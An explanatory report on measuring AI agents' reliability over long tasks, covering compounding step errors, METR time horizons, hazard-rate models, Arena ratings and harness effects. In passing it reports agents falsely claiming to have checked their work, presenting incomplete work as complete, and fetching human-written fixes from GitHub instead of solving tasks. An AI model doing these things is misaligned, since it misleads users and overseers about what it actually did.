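| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their implied accuracies per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 198 single steps, neither model would be likely to make a mistake.

The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A real agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. Their scoring also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and later corrects it.

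### Does accuracy stay the same from step to step?

The formula assumes that *p* is constant and that one step doesn't affect the next, but Sinha and colleagues' results contradict this. If a model got 99% of steps right throughout, half of its attempts would have failed by turn 69. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect at the start, but half of its attempts had failed before turn 15, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

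Accuracy may fall during a long task because the conversation gets longer, and also because the model sees its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues changed the share of wrong answers in the model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contained no errors, any fall since the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy fell somewhat even then, and it fell further as the share of errors grew, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct but still did worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake when the text already contains many.

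Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Since the leading models of 2026 generally reason before they act, the original finding may have little bearing on them. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA and the simulated online shop WebShop.

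Reasoning doesn't seem to remove the effect of length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models shorter and longer versions of a task that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared steps. The longer version also included longer lists for the model to consult, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. For one of the models, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt.

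A question in a fresh conversation only measures accuracy at the start, so two models with the same score can get very different results on long tasks. Suppose both get 99.9% of first steps right. One stays that accurate for 100 steps and finishes 90% of its tasks. The other's error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, which would be hard to notice from one step to the next, and it finishes 33%. A model that gets a constant 99.5% of steps right would finish 61%. Falling accuracy can therefore reverse the order of two models, which can't happen if errors compound at a constant rate.

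### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. Real tasks have no set number of steps, and two agents may take very different routes through the same one. One reason to focus on length, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill that a single step requires.

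The calculation starts with people. METR hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), or a quarter of *h* when *β* is 1.

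A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time, with mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes work that is long only because it repeats. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

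METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from it. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
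| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary of the update, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with METR's figure of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

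The growth is much clearer than the position of any one model. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly overlap, and the top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times the bottom. The newest models succeed at nearly everything in the January set, so few tasks are left to show where they start to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but the times for people to complete them are mostly estimates too.

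Errors in the human times matter a lot for a single model's estimated horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

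Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it can also produce odd results. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that improving on tasks a model rarely solves can lower its 80% horizon. Success on very long tasks flattens the fitted curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model does just as well as before on short tasks. A buyer who needs a reliable agent for half-hour jobs would do better to look at its success rate on jobs of about that length.

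### A constant failure rate per human minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. On this account, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the *hazard rate*. A constant hazard gives

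$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is *p*ⁿ with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. The horizon *h* works like a radioactive half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord's model uses an agent's 50% horizon to predict its horizons at other success rates, including ones METR doesn't report. It puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. Ord checked the 80% prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons at the time were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. His curve has one adjustable number where METR's has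 two, and it looked to fit METR's data about as well, but he ran no formal comparison.

If the hazard is constant, two agents with quite different horizons may differ very little over a short stretch of work. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes implies a 99.68% chance of getting through each minute of work, measured at human speed, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes implies a 99.78% chance. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point per minute makes Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 50% longer.

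People's results looked different. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

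Later analyses found a similar pattern in agents. They used the Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), where *s* sets the time scale. A *κ* of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a smaller *κ* means it falls over time. According to Zhao, Hamilton's 2026 analysis put *κ* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord changed his mind that year and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

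Zhao shows that the data can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks of any given length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of four hours. The agent will complete 67% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would then complete 4% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 13%, nearly all from the easier half. The hazard therefore appears to fall when results are averaged, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that whenever METR's *β* is 1 or less, the curve is equally consistent with a constant hazard in every task and with a rising one.

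Running an agent several times on the same task helps to separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, and an analyst can use how often they agree to correct for those differences. Zhao describes an anonymous 2026 paper that applied this correction to METR's data and found that the hazard rises during a task. But that finding only holds if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and an analyst can't tell whether it is from the final success or failure alone. Zhao's experiments suggest that it isn't always. They used tasks of different lengths that began with the same steps, and models got those steps wrong more often when the task was longer.

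Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from METR's data how difficulty for AI models rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With a constant hazard per minute, a 30-minute task should instead carry 15 times the accumulated risk of a two-minute one. Ord's rule is still useful for rough estimates, but it's weak evidence about what goes wrong during a task.

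### What repairs do to the calculation

The strict version of *p*ⁿ treats every mistake as fatal. In practice, an agent that breaks a program often gets an error message on the next step and can try again. Suppose it notices and repairs a mistake with probability *r* before the mistake does any lasting damage. A step then goes permanently wrong only if the agent makes a mistake and fails to repair it, so

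$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it never repairs its mistakes, 61% of the time if it repairs half of them, and 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. With nine in ten repaired, it finishes as often as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. It also beats an agent that gets 99.5% of steps right and repairs nothing, which finishes 61% of the time. A static benchmark would rank the 99.5% agent higher, because a model can't fix a wrong answer after the program marks it.

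Repair can also do harm. If the same agent wrongly "fixes" one correct step in 200, its success rate drops from 90% to about 55%. An agent therefore has to be able to recognise which of its steps are wrong, as well as be willing to try again. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no copy, can't be undone.

We know less about how well agents repair their mistakes than about how much those repairs matter. In early 2025, a constant hazard fit agents' results well, and Ord took this as a sign that they weren't very good at repair. That inference now looks weak, because agents that repaired a fixed share of their mistakes would also show a constant hazard, only a lower one. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested ignored earlier errors, but this doesn't show that they could repair them. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had changed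 the total by the right amount, so a model could get every later turn right and still end with a wrong total.

An agent's repair rate probably also depends on how much feedback the task gives about mistakes. In software, a crash or a failed test often reveals a mistake, but a model doing the running-sum task gets no sign that its total is wrong. A repair rate measured on programming tasks may therefore not apply to work such as drafting a contract.

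### The same information in one message or several

Exam questions usually contain everything a model needs, while people often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this difference in simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. In one condition the model received full instructions in a single message, and in the other it received the same information over several turns.

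All the leading models did worse when the information was spread out, by 39% on average (a figure in the same paper gives 35%). Most of the drop came from lower reliability, and a smaller part came from a decline in the models' best performance. The researchers conclude that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation "get lost and do not recover".

This is strong evidence that scores on complete questions overstate how well models do in conversation. It is weaker evidence about which model to choose, because if every model lost 39%, their order would stay the same. The experiment also used conversations rather than tasks with tools, and all of its models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be different now.

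Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants, and they report that a method aimed at this problem considerably reduced the drop in performance in a range of models. If they are right, a good question-answering score fairly measures what a model could do with clear instructions. Users would still see an agent fail unless they or the harness made the instructions clear.

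### Abilities that single questions leave out

Agents also need to keep track of what they have already done. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate when looking up numbers and adding them were tested separately than when they had to do both to keep a running total. A benchmark with separate questions for each skill would have missed most of this problem. Plain questions also don't test whether a model can choose the right tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash often chose the wrong one when Li and colleagues offered it every tool at once.

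Recovering from errors depends partly on checking for them. When Sinha and colleagues told models that didn't reason in writing to verify their own answers, earlier mistakes still caused some new ones. Deleting the earlier turns from the conversation reduced this effect. A developer can make this change in the harness, but an agent on a real task may later need some of the deleted information. An agent that falsely claims to have checked its work, as some did in Arena's sessions, leaves any error in place and gives the user no warning.

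An agent has to decide when its work is complete, whereas a model taking a multiple-choice test is finished once it picks a letter. The agent can stop too early or keep working on something that already works. The best of Yu and colleagues' ten post-trained models failed 19.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In any of those failures where the agent chose to stop rather than reaching a limit, it submitted a repair that didn't work. The score doesn't show how many of those bugs it could have fixed if it had continued. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the decision to stop more directly, by recording the step at which each agent first makes the claim that ends its episode, up to a limit of 20 steps. The chance of stopping at each step can then be compared between models like a hazard rate.

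## Do arena ratings show which model makes the better agent?

Static benchmarks are limited by their maximum score of 100%, but a model's arena rating can keep rising as long as people prefer its answers to those of its rivals. Like static benchmarks, though, arena ratings reveal little about how a model would do over a hundred steps, because most votes compare two single answers.

This problem comes from what people vote on. The formula that turns votes into ratings would work just as well if people voted on agents' finished work.

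### From votes to ratings

Arena's ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each language model *i* a single strength, *s*ᵢ, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the odds of a win:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j$$

The Elo scale expresses the same thing in larger units. Multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives ratings whose difference *d* predicts the first model's share of the votes that pick a winner:

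$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Chess organisations update a player's rating after every game because players improve and decline. A released language model normally stays the same, so leaderboard operators can use all the votes at once to calculate the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. They can then compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C.

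Only differences between ratings matter in this formula, so adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions. Ratings therefore can't show how often a model completes tasks, even if voters judge only task completion. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks and agent B 80%, and their failures are independent. A alone succeeds in 18% of contests (0.9 × 0.2) and B alone in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). A therefore wins 69% of the contests that have a winner, which puts it 141 points ahead. Now suppose A completes only 20% of tasks and B 10%. A alone still succeeds in 18% of contests (0.2 × 0.9) and B alone in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so A's lead is still 141 points, although a company that would have used either agent before might now reject both.

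The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every contest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, when the site was still called Chatbot Arena. Based on the two models' results against other models, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes, which is equivalent to a gap of 105 Elo points rather than the predicted 73.

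Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern in other related models. Compared with unrelated pairs, the log-odds (the left-hand side of the first formula) were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. They suggest that near-copies share most of their quirks, so votes between them depend on the few details in which they differ, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste. Near-copies also tie more often.

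This effect matters to a developer that wants to know how much a new version has improved, but less to a buyer, because correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The larger doubts about arena ratings concern the votes.

### What voters compare

Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 draws on 9.2 million votes. Arena classes about 3.1 million of them, or a third, under software and IT services, a field in which people often use agents. But voters in a text chat compare two passages of code on the screen. They don't have to run either one, and there is no codebase that the code could break.

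The mix of prompts has recently moved closer to agents' work. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted partway through into contests between two models. Prompts in these contests tend to be longer and harder, and are more often about code. The contests also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

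Arena corrects for biases like these by adding terms to the formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Each *x* describes something about the contest, such as which answer was on the left, and fitting the model to the votes estimates how much it shifts the odds. Arena's *style control* treats length and formatting the same way, as Bakshi and colleagues note. The corrected rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

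Style control can correct for answer length too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and the votes alone don't show which. Only the extra coverage helps an agent that fixes bugs. SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem because it scores code by running hidden tests, so the agent's description of the code doesn't affect the score.

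Voters may also miss mistakes, though they judged the short exchanges of 2023 nearly as well as experts did. Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck a sample of the site's early votes, using search engines where necessary. The voters agreed with the experts 72 to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time.

Arena has labelled over 1.3 million factual claims in roughly 130,000 text contests, or about ten per contest. Few visitors are likely to look up ten claims before they vote, and in the default rating a false claim lowers a model's rating only if voters notice it and care. Arena used the labels to build an alternative rating that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, but visitors have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

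An agent's false claim that it ran the tests is even harder to spot from its final message alone. Training a model to write messages people like could raise its arena rating without making it better at the work.

### Testing and training for the arena

Developers have strong reasons to aim for a high rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2 million contests and 243 models, found that Arena let a few large developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site.

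Picking the best of several variants' scores inflates the rating even if the variants are identical, because every measured rating includes some random error. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 20 points too high on average. For comparison, the top fifteen entries in Arena's November 2026 text ranking span 34 points. Votes collected after the release would gradually remove this inflation, as long as they count equally and the developer keeps the same model on the site.

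They wouldn't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between variants. A developer that tests 27 styles of answer can find the one voters like best, and voters will still like it after release. The rating then measures voters' preferences accurately, but it becomes a worse guide to anything else.

The rated model may not be the one people can use. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the version of Llama 4 Meta released "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down". Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of the tuned version's rating would have received a model that voters liked less.

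Singh and colleagues also found that developers received unequal amounts of data from the site. Each contest gives the developers of the two models a new prompt and a verdict on the models' answers. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

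Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of arena data. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts typical of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. In October 2026, Arena reported a similar result with images, saying that a training method using five million of its votes had lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place in its own text-to-image ranking.

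Some of this gain may be real improvement, since the prompts come from people who want useful answers. The language-model experiment measured success on arena-like prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model also became a better agent. But if two developers have equally good agents and only one trained its model on arena data, that model will probably have the higher rating.

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired, meaning that Arena had stopped showing them to voters without telling their developers. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older prompts against older opponents. Comparing it with a current model therefore depends on a chain of other models' results, which may be misleading if visitors' prompts have changed since.

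Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and accept private testing as long as Arena limits the number of variants and publishes every score. In December 2024, Arena had committed to showing models at a consistent rate. It released its ranking software a year later and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. Outsiders can now check more of its results, but neither release limits how many variants a developer can test privately.

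### A forecast of agent scores from arena ratings

Despite these problems, ratings could still be a good guide to agents if the models people prefer also tend to be more capable in general. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) relied on this when they forecast in February 2025 how well agents would do by January 2026. They first drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models over time and extended it to estimate the rating of a future leading model. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. With *x* for the release date, *z* for the rating and *y* for the score,

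$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The S-shape keeps scores between 0 and 1 and makes them rise fastest in the middle. For the second step, the researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. All 17 used the same simple harness, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in which a score of 1 matches human experts.

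Before making the forecast, they checked how well the method would have predicted past scores. Using 38 models, they fitted the curves to the earlier ones and predicted the later ones' scores on six question-answering benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. For the middle column, they used the later models' actual ratings or factor scores to make the predictions. For the last column, they used only the release dates to predict the leading models' scores.

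| Intermediate measure | Error when its value is known | Error starting from the release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (release date only) | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| General capability factor from other question scores | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Knowing a model's arena rating cut the error by almost half compared with knowing only its release date. This is good evidence that ratings reflect ability, since a rating that measured only how appealing a model's answers are would be unlikely to predict scores on GPQA. The general capability factor did slightly better, but the forecast used ratings because almost every leading model had one. The check included no agent benchmarks, so it doesn't show how accurately a rating predicts agent scores.

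The researchers made one forecast for agents in their simple harness and another for agents in the best reported harness. They had no RE-Bench data for agents in the best reported harness.

| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best harness, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified came close to the forecast for the best harness. When OpenAI explained in early 2026 why it had abandoned the benchmark, the best published score was 80.9%, six points below the predicted 87%. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that compared coding benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard in June with a reported 95.0%. The 90% milestone therefore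 fell within the interval, although nearly all the scores on that leaderboard were reported by the models' own developers. OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorised some of the fixes, which casts doubt on what scores this high mean.

The 54% is harder to check because that would require running the models of January 2026 in the same simple harness, and the harness makes a large difference. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62% in the best one.

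The forecast was a good one for its time. Pimpale and colleagues worried that it would prove too cautious, because it ignored the gains from training models to reason at length before they answer, yet agents had not quite reached the predicted score by January. But its success doesn't show that arena ratings identify the better agent, as becomes clear when the first equation is put into the second:

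$$y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$$

The forecast is an S-curve that depends only on a model's release date. Ratings helped to set the curve's steepness and position, but any two models released on the same day get the same prediction. A researcher could have made the same forecast without any arena votes by fitting a suitable S-curve to past SWE-bench scores.

Arena ratings and agent scores can also be strongly correlated simply because both rise over time. Among leading models, release date explained more than 91% of the variance in arena ratings, which means a correlation above 0.95. If release date also had a correlation of 0.9 with agent scores, ratings and agent scores would have a correlation of about 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86, even if ratings didn't predict which of two models from the same month was the better agent. Buyers usually choose between models released around the same time, so a more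 useful test would compare ratings with agent scores among those models.

### Ratings from agents' sessions

One way to run such a test is to set chat ratings beside ratings of the same models as agents. Arena's separate ranking for agents, called Agent Arena, doesn't ask people to vote between two of them. Visitors bring their own tasks to a single agent, and Arena scores what happens during the session. At launch it used five signals:

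- *Confirmed success*: the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for the task.
- *Praise or complaint*: whether the user's messages contained more of one or the other.
- *Steerability*: whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- *Bash recovery*: how many more commands the agent needed to get past a failed command that was its own fault.
- *Tool hallucination*: whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

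These tasks are much longer than the exchanges in the text arena. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool, and the average was 16.5 tool calls. Writing and debugging code made up about 26% of the tasks. In almost a third of recent sessions, the last turn had at least 128,000 tokens of input.

Arena assigns models to sessions at random. If users picked their own, people with the hardest tasks might choose the strongest model and make it look worse than it is. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks, so a difference in average results is an estimate of the difference the model makes. For each signal, a model's score is

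$$\hat{\tau}_t = \bar{Y}_t - \bar{Y}$$

where the first term is the average outcome in sessions that used model *t*, and the second is the average over all models, weighted as if Arena had used each of them equally often. If users approved 60% of one model's tasks and 50% of the average model's, its score for confirmed success would be +10 percentage points. Arena then averaged the signals. A repost of Arena's launch article lists the first results for 18 entries, which ran from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 at its high reasoning setting to −25.1% for Grok 4.3.

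The agent ranking measures longer work than the text ranking, but users can still misjudge that work. When a request had several parts, agents completed all of them 58% of the time and left one incomplete 34% of the time. In the remaining 8%, they dropped a part but presented the result as complete, and a user who doesn't notice the omission may click approve.

Some of the first signals also measured the wrong thing. The original steerability score counted only what happened after a user's correction, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit. Similarly, bash recovery counted only sessions in which a command had failed. The rules for detecting failures were also unreliable and sometimes counted an empty search result as an error. Arena redefined both signals in September and October 2026, and many models' standings changed when it replaced bash recovery with the rate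 of failed commands. By December, its overall index combined task completion, praise, steerability and the failed-command rate, and no longer included tool hallucination.

### Chat and agent rankings side by side

Six entries, each a model at a given reasoning setting, appear in the top fifteen of both Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 and its overall agent index of 6 December. The table also includes Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, which covers agents' coding sessions. Places on each list are in brackets.

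| Model and reasoning setting | Text rating | Agent coding index | Overall agent index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1527 (1) | 1291 (7) | 1307 (4) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1520 (2) | below the top 15 | 1231 (12) |
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 1512 (3) | 1327 (4) | 1315 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1507 (5) | 1315 (5) | 1280 (6) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1502 (8) | 1487 (1) | 1432 (1) |
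| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1502 (9) | 1263 (10) | 1273 (8) |

Among these six models, the text rating did not help predict which were better agents. Its rank correlation was −0.09 with the overall agent index and −0.26 with the coding index. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best agent by 73 points but ranked eighth in text, while Gemini 4 Argon ranked second in text and twelfth as an agent.

Six models are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, though. With so few, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the rank correlation is at least around 0.89 in either direction. Range restriction is also severe, because the six text ratings span only 25 points, which means the highest-rated model should beat the lowest-rated in just 54% of votes.

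Two weaker models have published ranks on both lists. Beam 1.0 was 117th of 427 in text and 65th of 76 as an agent, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 149th and 72nd. Adding them to the six raises the rank correlation with the overall agent index from −0.09 to 0.55. Eight models are still too few for a reliable figure, but question scores showed the same pattern. Ratings can probably separate strong agents from weak ones when the difference is large, but they are nearly useless for ranking the leaders, whose ratings are close.

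Some strong agents are also missing from the top of the text ranking. OpenAI has five of the top fifteen models on the overall agent index but none of the top fifteen in text. Some of its newer models may not have entered the text arena yet, but GPT-6 Astra joined in September and was outside the top fifteen in text, though it was seventh of 76 as an agent.

Choosing an agent by its text rating could still have been reasonable. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest text rating and was the fourth-best agent, and its median cost per task was $2.38, compared with $11.57 for Claude Fable 5.2. For many companies, Carbon could be the better purchase. But Gemini 4 Argon, rated only seven points below Carbon in text, would have been a worse purchase than Gemini 4 Neon, whose text rating was lower still.

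The agent side of the comparison has weaknesses too. Both rankings rely on visitors to the same website, and praise depends on users' taste much as votes do, so the two could agree partly because the same people like the same style. Task completion should depend less on taste, but its rank correlation with the text rating among the six models is also −0.09. Agent scores also vary with the reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1359 on the overall agent index at its maximum setting and 1280 at its high setting, and only the high setting appears in the top fifteen of the text ranking. A company that looked up the model's text rating would therefore have seen a result for a weaker version than the one it could use.

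## How much of an agent's score comes from the model?

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness it runs in, and its budget of steps, tokens and money. Changing the harness or budget can change that score a great deal, while the model's question scores and arena rating stay the same.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues used and 62.2% in the best public harness. Its GPQA score was the same in both cases, so a forecast based on that score alone could not have predicted both results.

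Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept their harness plain. It had a 2-million-token limit as well as the 50-message limit, and when a conversation grew too long for the model, it deleted the oldest messages except the instructions. The best harnesses on the public leaderboard typically gave the model more tools or more computation, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Comparing a basic harness with the best of many public entries therefore exaggerates the effect of a typical change of harness.

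### What the parts of a harness do

At every step, a harness sends the model a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions, and a list of *tool definitions*, which give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three programming harnesses. The system prompt and tool definitions take up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Extra tools let a model do a job in more ways but also make it easier to choose badly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Li and colleagues offered it every tool at once. Some models do well with fewer tools. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks changed by at most one task.

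On a repair task, an agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of working it out. Liu and Han allowed internet access in their early runs, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human-written fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access.

*Context management* is how a harness handles conversations that outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The harness can stop, delete old messages or replace them with a summary. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a study by Lewis, *Same Model, Different Harness*, that tested a harness that shortens old tool results. Shortening them roughly doubled the share of failing tests that the agent fixed when the window was small, but had almost no effect when it was large. mini-SWE-agent has no context management, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts with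 it ended because the window was full. Most of these were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the lack of context management probably prevented few successes.

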